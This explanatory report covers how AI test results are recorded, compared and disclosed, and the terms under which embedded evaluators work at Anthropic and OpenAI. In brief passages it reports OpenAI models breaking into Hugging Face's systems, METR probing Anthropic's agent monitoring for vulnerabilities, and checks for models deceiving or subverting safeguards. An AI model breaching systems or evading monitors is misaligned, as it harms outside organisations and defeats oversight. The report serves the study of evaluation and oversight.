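The database splits one model into two entries because its name is written in two ways. Batzner and colleagues list "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 test runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, in seventh and eighth place among the most tested models. Combined, they would be second, just ahead of GPT-4. The opposite mistake, putting different models under one name, may explain one of the largest disagreements in the audit. Llama 3.2 has an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, but Meta released it in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

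Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software had matched 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. They had developed the matching rules on the same data, so the software would probably do worse on new names.

### Missing settings and documentation

The audit treats two settings, temperature and the token limit, as basic. For tests of agents, it also requires the harness, the plan the agent follows and the limits on its work. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were missing every time. Even the 3.5% of combinations that reported every required setting may be impossible to repeat exactly, because the audit doesn't require the hardware or the random seed.

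A setting counts as missing if it is not in the database record, even when the evaluator published it somewhere else. DeepSeek's technical report, for example, gives the step and context limits for its coding tests. The 96.5% is therefore the share of results for which someone using the shared records would have to look elsewhere for settings before rerunning the test, not the share whose settings are secret.

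The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and third parties, although this comparison is fairer than most because both reported the same 180 pairs. The developers' average was 0.0%, and a single reported setting would normally have raised it, so their records were blank. But third parties also left out five settings in six. They may have done better partly because the database can read the logs of common harnesses automatically, while developers tend to publish their settings in prose.

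The documentation figure is the easiest to misread because it depends heavily on whether a benchmark has a "benchmark card". The 28 items include a benchmark's purpose, data sources, scoring method and known limitations, and the median of 10.7% corresponds to three of them. Most of the items come from the cards, which another program writes by extracting information from papers and data repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, the 64 with a card had 93% of the items on average, and the rest had 11%.

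The median benchmark is therefore one without a card. If the program produced equally complete cards for another 107 benchmarks, more than half would have one and the median would rise to about 93%, although nobody would have documented a benchmark any better. The 10.7% figure describes what this database offers its readers and is weak evidence of how carefully people document benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues also warn that full documentation does not make a test rigorous.

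### Two figures for disagreement

The audit reports that parties disagreed on 7.2% of pairs and in 51.9% of groups. For both figures, a disagreement is a gap of more than 5% of the metric's range, or more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first figure is based on model–benchmark pairs. More than one party reported scores for about 900 pairs, and for about 65 of these the scores differed by more than the threshold on at least one metric. The second figure is based on groups of scores from two or more organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. Of the 181 groups, 94 had scores that differed by more than the threshold. One pair can include several metrics, so about 65 pairs can account for 94 disagreements.

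The paper's appendix calls the two figures equivalent, but they measure different things. Each group belongs to one pair, so the 181 groups cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs. The other 700 or more apparently had no two scores on the same metric to compare. These pairs are counted as having no disagreement in the 7.2% figure, so it is not evidence that evaluators agree 93% of the time.

The 51.9% measures how often organisations get clearly different scores when they report the same thing, and it is best quoted with the number of groups, 181. The 7.2% is useful only for describing the database, as the share of pairs with several parties that carry a warning. Neither figure is an error rate for published scores, because a disagreement doesn't show that either score is wrong, as with the reading test in the 2024 pilot. The 181 groups are also 0.4% of all combinations, and they are unlikely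 to be typical because well-known models and benchmarks attract more testers.

The paper's counts are not entirely consistent. Its appendix reports that parties disagreed about six models on MMLU-Pro, but a screenshot of the project's website in the same paper compares seven sources for that benchmark and shows disagreements about 82 of 172 models. The website must use a different rule, though its rate of 48% is close to the 51.9%.

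### How much disagreement chance can produce

Reuel and colleagues apply the 5-point threshold to every test, whatever its size, and acknowledge that it ignores sampling variance. Suppose two evaluators test the same model on 200 questions each, and each draws its own questions from the same large pool. If the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

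√( 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ 200 )

Each question is worth half a point, so the smallest difference above the threshold is 11 questions. The normal curve gives these probabilities:

| True success rate | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a difference above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 29% |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 19% |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 8% |

Two flawless tests of a model that is right 80% of the time would therefore seem to disagree about one time in five. With three evaluators, the chance rises to almost 40%, because the audit compares the highest score with the lowest.

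In practice evaluators usually share a benchmark's questions, which makes chance differences smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If two evaluators use the same 200 questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores equally, and only the prediction variance affects the difference between the scores.

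How much sharing the questions helps depends on the model. Suppose it always solves 140 of the 200 questions, never solves 20, and solves the other 40 half the time. Its average is still 80%, but only those 40 questions can produce a difference between runs. The standard error of the difference falls from 4.0 points to 2.2, and the chance of exceeding the threshold falls from 19% to about 2%. If the model instead had an 80% chance of solving each question, sharing the questions would make no difference.

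Wang measured both kinds of variance on many benchmarks and found that prediction variance is usually the larger when two different models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the tasks must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are treated as separate samples. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A fixed threshold of 5 points is therefore too low for the first two designs and too high for the third.

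The threshold is also too high for large tests. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, two independent runs of a model that is right 95% of the time would differ by more than 2 points only about once in 50 tries. If a harness fault lowered a score by 4 points, the gap would almost certainly be too large to be chance, but the audit would not count it as a discrepancy.

Chance probably explains only a small part of the 51.9%. Even with separate questions and a model that is right half the time, chance would put half of the comparisons above the threshold only if tests had as few as about 80 questions. Some gaps are also far too large for chance to explain. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

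### Where developers are the only source

The database had scores from only one organisation for 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs. The true share is probably lower, because some second scores are missing from the database and others may be filed under a different benchmark name. The share also varies a lot between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 41% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

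When results come from only one source, that source is usually not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, third parties alone had reported results for 383 models, developers alone for 6, and both for 12. Developers were most often the only source on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and least often on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The lack of third-party results matters for agent benchmarks because scores depend heavily on the scaffold and budget, and nobody else has published a score that might reveal a problem.

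*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that most of the tests in developers' system cards are internal, so the 0.8% does not mean that outsiders check nearly all safety claims. That study counted the tests developers rely on when they release a model, whereas the database mostly contains benchmarks that anyone can run and use to rank models. A developer's private test of whether a model helps with bioweapons would count in the study but probably never appear in the database.

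The categories are approximate too. Reuel and colleagues had a small Claude model sort the benchmarks by name alone. It put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models, under law. People then reviewed the list and corrected 17 entries. Four more were ambiguous, including one that could belong under robustness or safety.

### Which models get tested

By May 2026 the full Every Eval Ever database held about 230,000 test runs. It listed 22,235 model names, far more than the audit covered. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba) had made 23 of the 24 most tested systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each appear twice in their table under different spellings, so the 24 entries cover at most 22 models, 21 of them from the five companies.

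Runs are concentrated only at the top of the list. The 25 entries with the most runs, one of which is a human baseline, account for about 8% of all runs, and thousands of other models share the rest. Many of those have very few results, so a buyer considering a less popular model may find almost no independent evidence about it. Testing also lags behind releases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had 4,443 runs, while GPT-5 had 452.

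About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The database therefore reflects what researchers choose to write papers about, which may not be what companies or governments test most.

One dominant source can also change an average. Across all the runs, 98% of records did not identify the service that ran the model, which is the relevant figure for someone picking a result at random from the database. If each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally, the service is missing from 73% of records on average. This average is a better guide to how a typical format records results, because a few huge sources don't dominate it.

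### Tests of social impact

A benchmark database can't show whether anyone has examined effects that benchmarks rarely cover, such as a model's energy use. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, searched for such evidence directly. They read the documents that developers had published with 186 model releases, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They looked for seven kinds of social impact:

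| Social impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

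The researchers scored each entry from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for a test described in enough detail to understand or repeat. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but much of this gap comes from subjects that developers didn't report on. A developer got a zero for every subject its release report left out, and those reports contributed 873 zeros. The third-party sources were in the sample because they covered the subject, so they had no such zeros. Without the zeros, the developers' average would be about 1.8, which is still lower than the third parties' average. The scores measure only how fully a report describes a test, so a badly designed test could score 3.

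Third parties can test a released model for bias or hate speech without the developer's help, but they rely on the developer to tell them how much electricity training used or what the data labellers earned. This helps explain why third parties produced 1,388 evaluations of sensitive content and none of working conditions.

Developers have also become less open about environmental impact. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only four and eleven models respectively, but Reuel and colleagues saw the same decline when they compared successive models from the same developer. An employee of one developer told them that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Reporting on bias also fell, but less steadily, with its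 average rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

The search favoured well-known models. The researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public rankings as third-party evidence, so they will have missed investigations by journalists and campaign groups. They interviewed just ten people, few of them from outside Europe and North America. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. They also left out reports by organisations such as UK AISI and METR because those reports deal with dangers like biological weapons. The study therefore can't show whether social impacts receive less attention than catastrophic risks.

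## Common rules for reporting a test result

Most of the results in that audit lacked the settings another evaluator would need to repeat the test. By late 2026 there were five main attempts to solve this problem, all voluntary. Government bodies had written three sets of guidance, and volunteers had built two shared formats for recording results.

| Rules or format | Meant for | What it asks for | Main omissions |
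|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Technical staff who run automated benchmarks | Clear objectives, documented settings, uncertainty, limited claims | Little on reliability or discrimination |
| NAAIMES's guidance | Third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests | A stated purpose, separate questions for tuning, full logs | How to interpret results, and tests of agents |
| ISED's principles | All evaluators | Purpose, method, model details, limits, conflicts of interest | A standard form, and a rule for how much to withhold |
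| Every Eval Ever | Anyone who has a result to share | Source, model, settings, scoring rule | Accepts records without settings |
| Evaluation Cards | People who read results | Nothing new, as it uses existing records | Whether the test was any good |

### What the guidance documents cover

CAISI released the draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft covers both language models and agents, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. That part recommends that evaluators consider publishing the result for each question alongside the average. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

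Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. It says running each task several times should be a basic requirement, while the draft treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks in a single run. Repeated runs could show that one always fails the same 30%, so its owner can give those tasks to people, while the other fails different tasks each time, so its owner has to check everything.

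The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models, running each task five times. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only slightly. They also found from transcripts of a customer service benchmark that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores did not show.

Civil rights groups objected that an evaluator could follow NIST's draft guidance without ever testing for discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 organisations signed, also asks NIST to recommend what evaluators should do when they find harm. NFHA, a fair housing organisation, had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. The letter warns that such a test stops working if the company behind the judge model withdraws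 that model. A test can therefore be impossible to repeat a year later even if the report names its judge model correctly.

The network's guidance builds on the American draft. NIST (2026) traces the guidance to a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent evidence that their advice is right.

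NAAIMES does not cover the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all its advice and still publish a headline that claims too much. It also leaves out agents, red-teaming, trials with human users and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it would not cover most of the sandbox, fraud and sabotage tests in earlier sections. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's marks, but outsiders benefit only if the evaluators share them.

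NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a good way to notice a faulty installation, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores differ will miss any fault that brings them closer together.

ISED's principles are the broadest of the three because they apply to every kind of evaluator and test. For example, if a language model graded the answers, the report should give that model's version and prompt and say to what extent people checked its grading. ISED wants more disclosure for systems that could do more harm, but doesn't specify thresholds. It also points evaluators to a report template from CAISI. It expects such templates to become more common but wants them to stay flexible, because rigid rules can encourage gaming.

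### How the two data formats work

Every Eval Ever is a format for storing one test run as a file that software can read. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into five blocks:

- who produced the result, and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested, and which service or software ran it
- the settings, such as temperature
- the score, its range and whether higher is better
- optionally, the individual questions, answers and marks

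The fourth block prevents simple misreadings. For example, a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. If a setting is unknown, its field stays blank rather than being filled with an assumed default.

The database also keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA 65B's different MMLU scores, each with its harness recorded. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record and have to correct or retract it openly.

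Evaluation Cards turn these records into pages for readers. Reuel and colleagues combine the records with descriptions of the benchmarks and add notices that show whether basic settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other scores for the same model differ. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

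The cards don't show whether a score is high enough for a given use. They also have no separate field for contamination, so a warning about it appears only if somebody has mentioned it among the benchmark's limitations. The label for who reported a score distinguishes developers from third parties, but doesn't by itself show who paid for the test.

### What "0.994 on MATH" means

Evaluation Cards replace the name of a benchmark with a path of up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a report that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH", a set of competition mathematics problems.

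| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection of benchmarks presented together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path supports only the claim that, in Artificial Analysis's results, GPT-5 correctly answered 99.4% of the questions in the advanced part of MATH-500. The headline suggests that GPT-5 has almost mastered a whole family of mathematics tests, but this result is not evidence about the rest of the family, and other evaluators should not expect to get the same score with their own setups.

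Even the full path omits settings such as reasoning effort, which is not one of the five levels. Elsewhere in the paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%. The difference could come from the split or from one of these settings. Readers have to look for the settings in the underlying record, which usually omits them.

The path also helps break up averages. Stanford's HELM project reported a mean score of 0.634 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Evaluation Cards split that record into five benchmark scores and the mean. Readers can compare one of the five, 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, with other evaluators' scores on that benchmark. The software labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of wider rankings, so the same answers don't count twice.

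### A complete report of "the model scores 83%"

The fictional company from the first section announced that its model "scores 83%" in science. The report below includes every item on ISED's list, with made-up details.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help students and schools judge how well the model answers written science questions. The test is not meant to support decisions about laboratory safety. |
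| Model | Model X, version of 3 November 2026, through the public API, with the usual safeguards on |
| Questions | 100 unpublished questions in English, without images: 40 in physics, 30 in chemistry and 30 in biology. Five teachers wrote them in September 2026. |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 16,000 tokens per reply, no tools, one attempt per question. The team chose the prompt using 40 other questions. |
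| Scoring | A judge model from another company (version and prompt attached) compared each answer with the key. Teachers checked 50 of its marks and disagreed with one. Refusals and cut-off replies count as wrong. |
| Result | 83 correct, 14 wrong, 2 refusals and 1 cut-off reply. The 95% interval for similar questions is 74% to 89%. |
| Limits | The test did not cover other languages, images or practical work. With one attempt per question, it does not show how consistent the model is. |
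| Conflicts of interest | The company developed the model, paid the teachers and ran the test. Nobody else has repeated it. |
| Access | The company has published the harness, all 100 marks and 20 sample questions that were not in the test. Government institutes can ask to see the rest. |

A one-sentence version could be "In our own test, Model X correctly answered 83 of 100 unpublished science questions in English (95% interval 74% to 89%)." This is hardly longer than a normal announcement but shows who ran the test and how small it was.

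The details also let readers draw their own conclusions. Someone who doesn't mind refusals can leave them out, along with the cut-off reply, and get 83 correct out of 97, or 86%. Readers worried about the judge model can see that one disagreement in 50 checks is weak reassurance, because the Wilson interval for that error rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The interval around the 83% does not include this uncertainty.

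The report can't prove that the questions were fair or that the company didn't run the test several times and publish only the best result. A company can make such selective reporting less likely by preregistering the test, which means recording the plan before collecting any data. NAAIMES describes this as good practice.

### Same settings or best settings

An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt may understate what some of them can do. Suppose models A and B score 83% and 78% with a shared prompt. After the evaluator spends a day improving the prompt for each model, A scores 85% and B scores 88%. The shared-prompt scores suit someone who plans to ask plain questions, and the improved-prompt scores suit a safety institute that wants to know what the models could do with skilled prompting.

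If the budget allows, the most useful report would include both pairs of scores and how much work went into the prompts. Readers could then see that a day's work on the prompts raised B's score by 10 points and A's by 2.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and rejected. This matters because the best of many attempts can score well by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 75 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80% with each. If the scores varied independently, the best prompt would score about 88%. The real effect would be smaller because every prompt is tested on the same questions.

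A fresh set of questions removes this bias but makes the final result less precise. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the reported score, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. With 100 questions, that could leave 25 for the final test. If the model got 21 right, its score would be 84%, with an interval from about 65% to 94%. On a benchmark this small, an evaluator would do better to tune on only a few questions, or to take tuning questions from elsewhere, as the invented company did.

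### What to publish and what to keep back

Because SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, outsiders could find the faulty ones, but models could also recite some of the solutions. CAISI keeps its PortBench tasks private, which avoids that kind of leak but prevents outsiders from checking for faulty tasks.

ISED proposes a compromise in which evaluators publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the public part, it may have trained on those questions. The secret part has to be large enough to show this. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, divided at random, and a model scores 88% on the public ones and 80% on the secret ones:

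| Public questions | Secret questions | 95% interval for the 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | About −0.5 to 16.5 points |
| 250 | 250 | About 1.6 to 14.4 points |

With 100 secret questions, even an 8-point gap could be due to chance. With 250, chance is an unlikely explanation.

ISED also keeps a large share of the questions secret because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. Such training could weaken the comparison between scores on the published and secret questions. A model trained on close imitations may improve on both, so the gap would stay small even though the model had in effect practised for the test.

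For dangerous subjects, publication can do harm directly. A test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons may contain correct instructions for making them, and a report on jailbreaks can teach people how to carry them out. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, such as how the evaluator built and checked the questions, and perhaps some harmless examples.
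- Governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies can get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- Developers may need detailed findings, including the weaknesses the evaluator found, so they can fix them.

Contamination and misuse call for different kinds of secrecy, so the levels do not form a simple scale from least to most access. A developer needs to know which jailbreak worked on its model, but it is also best able to train on the test questions. Once an evaluator shares a prompt that the model failed on, that prompt is no longer good evidence about the developer's next model. The evaluator therefore needs a supply of new prompts, or has to describe the weakness without giving the exact wording.

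A government can also run the test itself on data it keeps hidden, as NIST (2026) does in its AITE programme. Developers volunteer their models for testing in a closed environment. NIST tests all the models on the same data and scores them the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. Outsiders still have to trust NIST's questions and marking, unless an independent body can inspect them.

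### Will anyone fill in the forms?

A new reporting form will probably not change much. Reuel and colleagues themselves point out that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier checklists and documentation, which take work and often repeat what is in another document.

Both data projects are designed to avoid that work. Every Eval Ever has programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses, and it accepts records even if they are mostly blank. Accepting partial records is sensible for a database meant to cover the whole field, because a strict form would have excluded most existing results. Evaluation Cards rely on automatically written benchmark cards.

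But a converter can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down, so automation has mostly collected information that evaluators were already publishing. Batzner and colleagues found that records named the model 100% of the time, linked to a source 96% of the time, and included the temperature and the token limit only 23% of the time, with each reporting format weighted equally.

Fields that depend on someone volunteering new information have been filled in less often. Evaluation Cards have one field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained and another for a link to a preregistered plan. In June 2026, both were blank throughout the database. That may be a poor guide to long-term use, since the project was new and few people could have known about the fields.

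When software writes a description automatically, it checks that the description is accurate, but not that it includes the most important facts. Reuel and colleagues avoid grades and pass marks partly because they worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test.

By May 2026, Every Eval Ever had received more than a hundred contributions of data. Reuel and colleagues reported the same year that work to integrate Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face was under way, and that they were in contact with CAISI and UK AISI. These reports suggest some adoption and interest among researchers and institutes, but they are only weak evidence that developers have changed how they report their own tests. Volunteers maintain Evaluation Cards, and the project will make only essential fixes if it has fewer than two active maintainers.

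The official rules were still changing too. NIST's list of publications in December 2026 had no final version of AI 800-2, but it included a new draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, one of the subjects NAAIMES had left out. The draft was open for comment until February 2027.

Companies may have their own reasons to adopt a standard. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST reports that many organisations, especially in industry, expect standard documents to save writers and readers time and effort. The draft's requirements apply only to organisations that claim to follow it, so a company is free to ignore them, but if it claims to comply, others can check whether that is true.

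## Who answers for a test result

A test report can follow all these rules and still leave outsiders unable to check it, with nobody clearly responsible if it is wrong. In autumn 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside evaluators to work inside the company. The terms of these arrangements show how much an outsider can find out and how much of that the public will see.

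### From testing a model to working inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, often just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems, because that happened much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting independent evaluators use a developer's internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, usually in its offices.

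METR tried this twice on a small scale. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

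In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three of these agreements compare as follows:

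| Evaluator and company | Size | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and conversations with staff need confirmation |
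| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

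OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But the critics are right that the pilot falls short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

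Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and office space. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. These rules remove the most obvious financial pressure, but evaluators still need money, usually from donors, and still depend on the company for access.

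The rules on publishing test results have become looser. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. By October, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's reports. According to Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its models' design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

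Redactions can still remove most of what a reader would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check how that evidence led to the conclusions.

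METR was nevertheless able to publish its disagreement with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms can leave larger gaps. If Transluce found serious deception in an internal-only model and none in the released ones, its public report could cover only the released models, while the full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers therefore could not use a reassuring public report from this pilot to judge the internal models.

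Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, since an employee may be mistaken. It also gives the company some control over the tips that are most likely to lead an outsider to an unknown problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and describe how the refusal limits its conclusions.

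*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because publishing it gives criminals nothing to use.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure evaluators' new access produces useful results. A desk and a company laptop give evaluators access, but they also need a specific claim to test, a method that could show it to be false, and enough data.

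By the same arithmetic as for clean sandbox tests, an evaluator would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts to be fairly sure of seeing a kind of deception that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. The calculation doesn't apply if the company chose the transcripts, because nobody outside the company would know how typical they were.

Apollo has at least stated its claims in advance. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use. To support this claim, Apollo will need to report how much internal use it examined and how reliably its method would have detected an attempt.

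Huo reports many open questions about both the science and the independence of outside evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Work by embedded evaluators is hard to repeat because few others can get the same access.

The companies argue that outsiders are still useful. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hoped to find. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and share reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable solution, but it requires the public to trust the evaluator instead of checking the evidence.

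### How independent the evaluators are

Whether that trust is justified depends partly on the evaluators' own interests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter in September that more than 100 people signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings.
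- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for specific reasons such as privacy and security.
- Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering results, for example by suing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

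By these standards, Transluce's agreement falls short on access. It also falls short on publication, because the ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes beyond redaction. Transluce plans to document its terms using the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, so readers can compare them with other agreements.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is too weak. The standard covers current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while hoping to be hired by it. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Wider disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would easily close some of these gaps.

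Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. A company that dislikes a report can refuse to renew the agreement rather than sue, and evaluators know this while they are writing. In its letter, the forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but money can't replace access that only the company can give.

Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an assessment written for the public.

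Hopes of a job or another invitation might lead an evaluator to underrate a danger, but critics also suspect bias in the opposite direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties might lead them to overrate a danger. Embedding several evaluators with differing viewpoints, as the letter recommends, helps only if the public can see where they disagree.

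### A dispute about voting advice

When outside testers have no special access, the company can dispute whether they tested the right product. In an October 2026 test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

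Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the website, and no organisation was responsible for deciding who was right.

Both statements could be true. The developer interface may have lacked safeguards that make little difference to the answers, or the results called "comparable" may differ in a way that matters. The easiest way to find out more is to look at existing evidence. The nonprofit could publish every question and answer with the date, the interface and the official source it used for marking. Anthropic could list the safeguards, standing instructions and search tools active in each interface that month.

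If the records don't settle it, someone could ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same days, using the same version of Claude. The graders should not know which answer came from where. Suppose the results for 200 questions were:

| | Wrong on the website | Right on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the developer interface | 45 | 22 |
| Right in the developer interface | 10 | 123 |

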